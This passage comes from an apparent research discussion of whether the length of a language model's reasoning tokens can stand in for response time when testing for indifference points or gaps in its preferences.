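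A model that answers with a single letter has no direct equivalent of response time, because it does roughly the same amount of computation for each token however close the options are. If the model reasons first, the number of reasoning tokens is a better candidate, though it also depends on the length of the descriptions, how the developer trained the model to reason and the limit the researcher sets. Ajayi and colleagues logged token use to work out their costs, and kept the raw responses from the runs with reasoning. Where those responses include the reasoning, a researcher could plot its length along each ladder. If the model has a single point of indifference, the length should peak at one step. If the length stayed high across several steps that the model could easily rank against each other, a gap in the model's preferences would be a more plausible explanation, although unlike options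 may also take more words to compare.
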